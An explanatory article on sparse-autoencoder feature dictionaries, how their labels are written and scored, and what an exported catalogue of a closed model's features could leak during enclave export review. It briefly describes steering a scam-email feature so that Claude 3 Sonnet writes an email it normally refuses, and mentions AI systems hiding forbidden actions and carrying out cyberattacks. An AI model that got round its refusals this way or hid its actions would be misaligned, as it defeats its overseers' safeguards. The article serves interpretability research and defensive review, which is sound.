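# What labelled feature dictionaries reveal about a closed AI model's dangerous knowledge and training data

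## Feature dictionaries, their labels and the parts of an export

While a large language model processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to make these lists readable, and one way they do this is by building feature dictionaries. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to be active on one kind of content, such as a country, a bridge or a mistake in computer code. A dictionary stores thousands or millions of features as numerical vectors. Researchers usually have a second language model write a short label for each feature, and the labels, sample texts and some statistics form a searchable catalogue.

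Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Others keep the weights secret and sell access to their models, which are called closed. A catalogue for a closed model describes internals that the developer otherwise keeps secret. How much it reveals depends on how each of its columns was produced.

### Neurons and features

A neuron is a single number in the network that rises or falls with the input. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried to interpret individual neurons in 2022 and 2023, but found that some respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that can be active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

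The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and every neuron takes part in many combinations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide from September 2026, illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second together mean cat, the first and third mean chair, and the second and third mean bread. Because the first neuron is active for both cat and chair, its activity alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

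The same idea can be described geometrically. If the model's state at some stage consists of D numbers, that state is a point in a D-dimensional space, and a combination of those numbers is a direction in that space. At most D directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. When D is large, however, many more can be nearly perpendicular, which is enough for the model to keep the concepts mostly separate. Features are meant to be these nearly perpendicular directions.

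In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether features are simply individual neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model made by their employer, Anthropic. They compared a random subset of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the model's earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also had a language model explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features were significantly more interpretable on average. However, they describe the underlying theory as useful in practice but not yet well tested.

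### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features out of many. They don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. Templeton and colleagues applied an SAE to the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

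They first ran a large body of text through the model. For every token (a word or a piece of one) they recorded the D numbers in the residual stream as a vector **x**, scaled so that its average squared length was D. The SAE then works in two steps. Its encoder turns **x** into F activity values, one for each feature, where F is much larger than D:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

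In words: multiply each number in **x** by a weight that belongs to feature *i*, add up the products, add a constant, and replace the result by zero if it is negative. ReLU is the name of that last operation. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the activity values:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

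Here **v**ᵢ is a list of D numbers, the vector of feature *i*. The decoder multiplies each vector by the activity of its feature and adds the results to a constant vector, **c**. Training adjusts all the weights and constants so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert$$

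The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each feature's vector because training could otherwise shrink it by pairing tiny activity values with very long vectors.

A small example shows why the sparsity penalty matters. Let **x** be (1.2, 1.6), and let the dictionary hold three vectors of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild **x** exactly from the first two vectors, with activities of 1.2 and 1.6 and a penalty of 2.8λ. It can also rebuild **x** from the third vector alone, with an activity of 2 and a penalty of only 2λ. So if texts about bridges often push the model's state in the direction (0.6, 0.8), a feature that points that way lowers the loss on those texts, and training tends to produce one.

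The penalty on activity also makes activity strengths systematically too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the toy case with λ at 0.1, giving the third feature an activity of 1.95 instead of the correct 2 slightly lowers the loss, because it adds 0.0025 in error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. This bias matters to anyone who reads activity strengths from a catalogue. Shu and colleagues describe a variant, the TopK SAE, that has no such penalty and keeps only the K largest activities for each token.

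Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The dictionaries therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and a catalogue of their features does not cover that part.

Many features in a large dictionary are also useless. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was roughly 2% in the small dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the large one, which left about 12 million of its 34 million features live. A feature that is active once in 50 million tokens will usually look dead in a sample of 10 million, so an export of "all live features" can leave out some of the rarest content by accident.

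### How a feature gets its label

At this stage a feature is a vector with an identifying number. Feature 31164353 in the large Sonnet dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but the vector itself contains no such description.

The first step is to collect activating examples. Researchers run a body of text through the model and the SAE, and for each feature they keep the snippets on which it is most active, with the activation strength marked at each token. Templeton and colleagues mostly showed snippets from a feature's top 20. They also sampled snippets at random from evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum activation, which gives a fairer picture of what the feature usually responds to. They took their examples from The Pile (without its "books3" part) and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, and did not use Anthropic's internal training data. Another team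 could use internal training data, and the snippets would then be excerpts from that data.

Next, a language model receives the snippets and writes a short description of what they have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI established this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect.

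To score a label, researchers give a model the label and some snippets that weren't used to write it. The model predicts how active the feature will be at each token, and the researchers compare its predictions with the recorded activity. If the recorded values across five tokens are 0, 0, 7, 9 and 0, a label that leads the model to predict 0, 0, 8, 8 and 0 scores well, while one so broad that the model predicts 5 at every token scores poorly, even if it is loosely true. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, both to explain features and to predict their activity on held-out text.

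In a second test, Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations for each of a few chosen features, on a scale from 0, where the label has nothing to do with the text, to 3, where the label cleanly identifies the text. Because this grading starts from texts on which the feature is active, it cannot show how often the feature is inactive on texts that the label seems to cover.

This work has to be automated because nobody can label millions of features by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline for doing so, along with five scoring methods that take less compute than the earlier standard. One of them, intervention scoring, examines how changing a feature's activity affects the model, and explains some features that the older methods miss.

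In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose competing explanations for a feature and test them on targeted prompts. They report better results than labelling each feature in a single attempt, chiefly on Google's open Gemma-2 models. Labels in ordinary prose can still be vague or inconsistent, as Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes*, so a reviewer should treat a label as a hypothesis about a feature.

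### Dictionaries at the end of 2026

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues described scaling SAEs as a major priority of Anthropic's interpretability team, but it no longer is. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that over the preceding year it moved substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

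One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable evidence of what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down. Another reason is that real misconduct by AI systems needs to be investigated, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can attack directly. Disappointment with dictionaries probably contributed to the change. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie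 detection.

Some attention has gone to tools whose output is already in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs have taught the company a great deal but that such tools "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the newer method, which trains one language model to describe an internal state in sentences and another to rebuild the state from the description. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, October 2026) extended a different line of work, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers.

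Researchers are still developing SAEs, though. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant from the company's fellows programme and called SAEs a valuable tool.

A feature dictionary is a fixed list. Once someone has paid to build it, it is a file that others can search for purposes its makers never had in mind. The newer natural language autoencoder has no list to copy, because it writes a fresh description for every internal state. Its two halves also start as copies of the model under study, so exporting one for a closed model would mean handing over something close to the model's weights. Any company would see that problem without an elaborate review, but a catalogue of labels looks much more innocent.

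### What an export can contain

The labels are the smallest part of an export and the easiest to search. They could show that the model represents a hazardous subject in some detail, or that its training covered a product or skill the owner has not announced.

The activating examples contain actual text, so they could expose private, copyrighted or confidential passages without any need for interpretation. The strength marks leak less, but because they fall on tokens, an outsider with enough snippets could work out how the model splits text into tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a simplified tokenizer in their publication, and they cite safety and competition as reasons for such choices.

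Figures on how often each feature is active could reveal the proportions of the training data, such as how much of it was computer code or medical writing, but only if someone measured them on text that resembles the training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's training data, and activity counts from such a mixture would be informative. Counts from a public text collection would mostly describe that collection.

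An export may also list which features lie close together. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two features' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Near the immunology feature in Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found groups of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal immunity farther away. A list of neighbours could show how finely a dictionary divides a sensitive subject. Leaving the list out gives limited protection, because anyone with the labels can sort them by topic and roughly reconstruct the groups.

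An attacker who has the weights could use the vectors to steer the model's behaviour. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when Templeton and colleagues held its scam-email feature at ten times the highest activity they had recorded. A person who can only type prompts into a public website cannot do this. That person could still learn D by counting the entries in a single vector, and D is one of the factors that determine a model's size. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Sonnet.

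### The enclave, the review and the request

A secure enclave is a closed computing environment where outside researchers can study a model's weights but take out only what somebody has approved. They run their experiments and look at the results on machines that the owner or a trusted third party controls. National statistics offices have long made similar arrangements for scholars who work on tax or census records. In export review, a reviewer considers what a hostile or curious reader could learn from a file, then approves it, refuses it or sends it back for changes. A wrong approval is hard to undo because copies cannot be recalled.

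Suppose an outside team has spent some months in such an enclave with a closed model and has trained an SAE about as large as the largest one for Sonnet. The team asks to take out a catalogue of the 12 million live features, with a label and 20 examples for each but without the vectors. The reviewer should first ask which body of text the examples came from and whether the file also includes activity counts or lists of neighbouring features, as catalogues often do.

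The request is for a modest kind of material, but there is too much of it for one person to read. Twenty examples for each of 12 million features make 240 million snippets. At ten seconds each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 17 years to read the labels and more than 330 years to read the snippets. So the reviewer has to rely on samples, searches and automatic filters. Random samples will probably miss rare entries. If 12 of the 12 million entries were sensitive, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one of them.

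The catalogue could disclose four kinds of information. It could reveal dangerous capabilities, if its labels show hazardous knowledge that the owner has tried to keep from users. It could reproduce memorised documents, which are training texts that the model can repeat closely. It could reveal the make-up of the training data, which companies guard as a trade secret and which may matter in court. It could also reveal unreleased behaviour, such as a skill or rule of conduct that the owner has trained into the model but not yet made public.

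The labels supply much of the evidence on capabilities, training data and unreleased behaviour, so a bad label can raise a false alarm or hide a real problem in those areas. The exposure of documents doesn't depend on the labels, because a snippet that quotes a confidential letter discloses the letter however it is labelled.

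## Checking whether the labels are accurate

A label can reveal information about a model only where it is accurate. Suppose a feature is labelled "nerve agents" but is active on any text about industrial chemistry. The label tells a reader nothing reliable about the model's knowledge of nerve agents, though it may still bring the owner bad publicity. Teams that ask to export a catalogue often include average label scores. The reviewer needs to know what those scores measure, because some misleading labels score well.

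### How researchers score labels

A label can be wrong in two ways. It has poor specificity if the feature is often active on texts the label doesn't describe, and poor sensitivity if the feature is often inactive on texts the label does describe.

In simulation, the older scoring method, a model predicts a feature's activity from its label. Paulo and colleagues object that researchers traditionally run this test only on snippets where the feature is active. Most features are inactive on more than 99.9% of the data, so the test leaves out nearly all the text where a label could be wrong.

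Two of their cheaper tests include snippets on which the feature is inactive. In detection, a grading model reads the label and several whole snippets, then picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the grader decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Each label was tested on 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, so guessing scores about 0.5.

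The median label in a dictionary of 131,000 features from Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. A larger dictionary from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B had higher medians, 0.81 and 0.83. A detection score of 0.74 means that the grader sorted about 148 of the 200 snippets correctly, and a quarter of the Gemma labels scored below 0.63.

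A better labeller might not make the labels much more accurate. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the Gemma labels, and labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly the same, as did labels that people wrote for 100 of the features. Many features may have no short, accurate description, or the 40 snippets each labeller model saw may be too few to reveal one.

The tests can also disagree. One Gemma feature, labelled in part "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The grader could identify a marked "is" as the right sort of word, but it couldn't predict which sentences would activate the feature. Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings of 81 labels on a four-point scale, but a reviewer should ask for detection scores too, because a label can score well on fuzzing and still be a poor guide to when the feature activates.

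A team on a budget may well label every feature but test only a small sample, because testing costs far more than labelling. Paulo and colleagues estimate that Llama 70B can label a million features for $200, while a detection test costs $588 per 100,000 features. For the 12 million live features in the example request, labelling would cost $2,400 and the detection test about $70,600. Simulation would cost at least $430,000.

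Templeton and colleagues used a specificity rubric for Claude 3 Sonnet that gives more detail about individual activations. It grades how well the label matches the text on a scale from 0 (complete mismatch) to 3 (clean match). A grade of 1 means the label is only vaguely related to the text, or is related to a part of it far from the active tokens. A grade of 2 means the label is loosely related to those tokens or fits the text near them.

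In "Scaling Monosemanticity", Claude 3 Opus judged all the strong activations of four features to be highly consistent with their labels, but the researchers had picked these features for their straightforward meanings. Sensitivity, or whether a feature activates whenever its concept is present, was harder to quantify because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, the researchers ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in each language.

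### Labels written from the strongest examples

The grades for these features fell as their activity weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, emphasizes this decline, arguing that the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. It argues that the label fits only very strong activity, which its author estimates by eye at less than 10% of the feature's activations.

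The way researchers choose snippets can hide this. Templeton and colleagues took some of their snippets from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, but the bands contain very different numbers of activations. If 90% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest of ten bands and each band supplies the same number of snippets, only a tenth of the snippets represent that 90%. The commentary suggests printing each band's share of activations beside it, which a reviewer could easily demand.

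Templeton and colleagues are less worried, because weak activity may reflect uncertainty in the model about whether a concept is present, or text about something related, such as another San Francisco landmark. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. One reply to the commentary makes a similar point but adds that removing weak activity still makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

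This dispute probably doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the model represents the bridge, since the strong activations show that it does. But it matters a great deal for activity counts, because if most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, their count is a poor measure of how often the bridge appears in the text.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the snippets that activate a feature most strongly had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for labels written from snippets across the whole range of activation. For one feature, the label based on the strongest snippets was about buffers as things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the feature also responds to "buffs" and to Buffy, the television character. The label based on that sample had a detection score of 0.93, up from 0.74.

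Using the wider sample can also make a label worse. For another feature, the labeller wrote a good label about food and leftovers from the strongest snippets, with a detection score of 0.89. From the wider sample, it wrote a confused label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54. Ideally a team would write both labels and keep the one that scores higher on new snippets from the whole range.

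### Tests designed to prove a label wrong

Randomly chosen inactive snippets make the test easy to pass. If a feature responds only to goalkeepers and the inactive snippets are mostly recipes and legal notices, the label "football" will pass even though it is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish between similar features.

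Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also find in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that labels tend to be too broad. They test each label on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do, which is a more effective way to refute bad labels. In the football example, these sentences would describe strikers and referees.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests supposed reasoning features by constructing counterexamples. The researchers first insert tokens into other text to see whether particular words are enough to activate a feature. If they aren't, the researchers have a language model write passages that contain no reasoning but might activate the feature anyway, along with paraphrases of real reasoning that might fail to activate it. A feature that activates on "therefore" in a cake recipe,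 but not on a proof without that word, should not be labelled "logical reasoning".

The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that a label must be tested on held-out contrasts and shown to fit its feature better than neighbouring ones. It cites a 2026 finding that descriptions which predict a feature's activity may also fit unrelated features. A reviewer should therefore discount a high score from a test that used only random negatives.

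Newer labelling tools make some of this checking easier. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built AI agents that record the explanations they try and the tests they run, and a reviewer could ask to see those records. Boggust and colleagues write labels in a structured language that is as accurate as free prose and describes features more consistently. Consistent wording should also make a catalogue easier to search, both for the reviewer and for anyone who later obtains the file.

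### When a feature is active and what it does

Even an accurate label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, and the feature's effect on the model may be quite different. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers described two features that respond to the word "green" and were both active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. The snippets that activated them most strongly looked alike, and so did the words they promoted. When the researchers suppressed one, the model answered "Red" instead of "Green". Suppressing the other had no effect on that question, but it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the numerical code for green.

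The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 would mean it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given only the strongest snippets, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. These experiments are small and preliminary, and they used a method related to the SAE rather than the SAE itself, but they suggest that snippets alone are little better than guesswork for identifying which of several similar features affects an answer.

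Some features can be understood only from their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads Gemma to produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. A labeller that sees only those texts will probably describe the feature badly.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the model's weights instead of snippets to work out which words each feature promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its ten most promoted words are similar in spelling and meaning and its influence is concentrated on few words. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model qualify, though these shares depend on thresholds that are a matter of judgement. Liu and Deng also compared semantic features with similar non-semantic ones in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching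 off the semantic feature had the larger effect on the promoted word. The non-semantic features may have less visible effects, such as influencing which earlier words the model attends to.

It is tempting to settle the matter by steering: raise a feature's activity and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. The survey gives a counterexample, which is easiest to follow with some invented numbers. Let a model's state have three entries, (1, 0, 1) for text A and (0, 0, 0) for text B. Later layers ignore the first entry but respond to the second and third. Now take a feature with this vector:

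$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The feature's activity is about 0.71 on A and 0 on B, so the label "texts like A" is accurate. Adding 0.71**v** to the state for B gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output changes because the second entry has risen. This steering test seems to confirm the label, but the feature plays no part in how the model normally handles A, because on A the second entry is 0 and the third produces the output.

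### Training the dictionary again

A label also applies only to the dictionary it was written for. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the same model and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a close match when training used 5 million tokens, and 29% when it used 50 million. Label scores did not follow the same trend, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Good label scores are therefore no evidence that a second team would find the same features.

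Ghosh and colleagues review earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that changing the random numbers at the start of training produces substantially different features from the same data. One dictionary might divide a subject into viruses and bacteria, for example, and another into human and animal disease. Ghosh and colleagues also cite two studies that make this result less alarming. One found that different dictionaries cover similar spaces, and the other found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed to rebuild the model's states.

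According to a rough tally in the commentary on the Sonnet study, 7 of the 22 safety-related features listed for the dictionary of 1 million features had counterparts in the list for the dictionary of 34 million. This is weak evidence because, as someone noted in reply, the published lists were probably incomplete.

Export approval of one dictionary doesn't carry over to a retrained one, because a second dictionary of the same model may divide a sensitive subject more finely, and an outsider who has both can combine them. A missing label doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge either, since a dictionary can miss a concept.

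### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

The most awkward result for label scores is that they can fail to distinguish trained models from models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the ordinary Pythia models, on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers, and on Pythia's published weights from before any training. These open models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and graded 100 features from each SAE.

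The random models often had fuzzing scores close to those of the trained ones, especially among the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word in a trained model's input with fresh random noise, so that a repeated word was represented differently each time, and scores dropped almost to chance.

The labels help to explain this. One feature from a randomized model is labelled "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", but in its strongest snippets it is active only on the word "tasks". Another, according to its label, responds to people or entities that have authority over something. Its snippets mention an orchestra in Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions and the Marvel character Tony Stark, and it is active on "Stark" each time.

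A random network can support such features because it treats the same word in roughly the same way whenever it appears. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of word or concept vectors, **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix W, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x} = z_1(W\mathbf{d}_1) + z_2(W\mathbf{d}_2) + \dots$$

The vectors differ but the strengths are the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover them. Real networks also have other operations. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the structure of language or add structure of their own.

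An SAE trained on a random model could also have a feature for the word "anthrax" if the text collection mentions it often enough. A labeller that knows what anthrax is might label that feature "biological weapons". The label would be plausible and might score well, but the knowledge in it would come from the labeller and the text, because the random model has none.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. They measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

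$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity, across its strongest snippets, that falls on token t. A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some high-entropy features had good labels. In random models, entropy stayed low, and features with higher entropy had worse labels. So a good label is better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned when the feature's entropy is high, though entropy is only a rough guide.

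It is unclear how far this applies to a much larger closed model, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that random baselines are competitive with a fully trained SAE on four important measures. Chanin audited a standard set of quality measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two should not be used and the rest are noisier than expected. I wouldn't read anything into a difference of 0.02 between two catalogues' average scores.

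### Why most hits can be false

A reviewer who searches 12 million labels for a hazard faces a further problem, even if the labels are quite good. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 features really concern the hazard. The search finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest. It returns 480 true hits and about 1,200 false ones, so only about 29% of the hits are right:

$$\frac{480}{480 + 1{,}200} \approx 0.29$$

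An error rate of 1 in 10,000 across almost 12 million harmless features produces almost 1,200 errors. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Hazard features | Share found | Wrongly flagged | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 480 | 1,200 | 29% |
| 600 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 33% |
| 600 | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 480 | 120 | 80% |
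| 60 | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 1,200 | 4% |

Finding every hazard feature barely improves the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false flags to a tenth of their number raises it to 80%. So a headline such as "model contains 1,680 bioweapons features" could be mostly wrong even if the search worked as intended.

A reader can filter out false hits by reading each hit's snippets. At 20 snippets per feature and ten seconds per snippet, reading all 1,680 hits takes about 93 hours. If the reader keeps 95% of the true hits and rejects 95% of the false ones, 456 true and 60 false hits remain, so 88% of the remaining hits are true. The improvement will be smaller if the snippets that misled the labeller also mislead the reader. Reading the hits also doesn't recover the 120 features that the search missed.

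Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* offers a statistical method for limiting the expected share of false results across a large dictionary. The method involves switching features off and measuring the effect, so it tests whether a feature is necessary for some behaviour, not whether its label is well worded.

### A spot check

A reviewer could ask the enclave team to run the following check before relying on the labels. The sample sizes are suggestions.

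1. Draw 400 features at random from the whole catalogue and another 400 from the hits of each sensitive search. If 29% of the hits are right, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about 4.5 percentage points of that. The sample from the whole catalogue measures general label quality and will probably contain no hazard features at all.

2. Collect fresh snippets that the labeller has not seen. Rank each feature's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and take ten snippets from each. Add 100 inactive snippets, at least half of which should be difficult: some with the same words in another sense, and some that activate neighbouring features.

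3. Have a different model from the labeller run the detection and fuzzing tests, then grade the active snippets from 0 to 3, and have a person repeat part of the work. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a grading prompt with useful grounds for rejection. It tells the judge to be wary of vague labels such as "terms" or "descriptions", to reject features whose marked words have unrelated meanings, and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the sentence.

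4. Shuffle the labels among the features and run the tests again. The scores should fall to about 0.5, and if they don't, the test is too easy. Where the budget allows, train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and compare its scores and entropies too. Treat a hazard label on a feature that responds to a single word as evidence about the text until other tests show more.

5. Estimate what the search misses. Gather about 100 passages on the sensitive subject from several sources, run them through the model and list the features that are most active on them. After discarding general features, such as those for punctuation or academic prose, check how many of the rest the search had flagged. The result depends on the choice of passages, so someone other than the person who wrote the search terms should choose them.

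6. For any label that could decide the outcome, switch the feature off on prompts where it is normally active and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. Do the same with an unrelated feature of similar strength for comparison. If nothing changes, the label may still describe the text correctly, but nobody should cite it as evidence of what the model can do.

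## Working out what the catalogue shows about the mix of training data

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Mixture Inference* that choosing how much code, fiction or foreign-language text to put into a model's training data takes extensive experiments that few organizations can afford. A rival with a catalogue could try to skip some of those experiments. If a dictionary has a feature for a concept, the concept was probably common in some body of text. The rival would still have to work out how common it was, and in which text.

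### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how completely their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered a subject, for example whether every major city had a feature. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the five explanations picked out the concept as the most important part. An explanation about mid-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was just specific enough to count, while one that said "such as" Feynman was not.

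The dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32. They may have missed some features that ranked below the top five on the prompt or that Sonnet explained badly. The model can also represent a borough without a dedicated feature by combining broader ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

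They then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They chose four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 concepts in each. The concepts had to be single words with few other common meanings, and some had to be much rarer than others. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAE's training text.

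This count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" among mentions of the metal and misses any name followed by a comma or full stop. If it missed half of all mentions, the true frequencies would be twice the measured ones.

In all four categories, common concepts usually had features and rare ones usually didn't, and the larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. The frequency threshold, at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have its own feature, was similar across the categories. In each dictionary it was slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

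$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the results for the three dictionaries fell roughly on a single S-shaped curve. The curve has no sharp cutoff, so some concepts above the threshold have no feature and some below it do.

Zipf's law may explain the rule, though Templeton and colleagues offer this only as speculation. Under the law, the *n*th most common item in a large collection has a frequency of about *c*/*n*, where *c* is a constant, so the second most common item occurs about half as often as the first. If an SAE's N live features represented the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would have a frequency of about *c*/N. The observed rule follows if *c* is slightly below 1.

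### The threshold in numbers

The table applies the rule to the three Sonnet dictionaries. The last column assumes a hypothetical training corpus of 10 trillion tokens with the same mix as the SAE's text.

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Threshold frequency | Mentions in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens | 10 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 3.7 million |
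| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 830,000 |

For the largest dictionary, the calculation is

$$\frac{10^{13}}{1.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 830{,}000$$

These figures are slightly too high, because the measured thresholds were a little below 1 divided by the number of live features. But the scale is right, and it means a concept can come up hundreds of thousands of times in training and still have no feature of its own.

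Suppose the owner trained the model on internal documents that mention a secret project 5,000 times. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is one mention per 2 billion tokens. A dictionary would need about 2 billion live features, almost 170 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had, before the project was more likely than not to have its own feature. If an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the text needed to train the SAE would grow in the same proportion.

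The labels are therefore unlikely to reveal a small confidential source, although the example texts may quote one. They are more likely to reveal the large sources of training data, which matter most to a competitor.

### From the catalogue back to the training text

An outsider would have to run this inference in reverse, starting with the labels and estimating the frequencies. A single label is weak evidence. To see why, suppose that the chance of a feature follows this invented curve, where *f* is the concept's frequency:

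$$P(\text{feature}) = \frac{f}{f + f_{50}}$$

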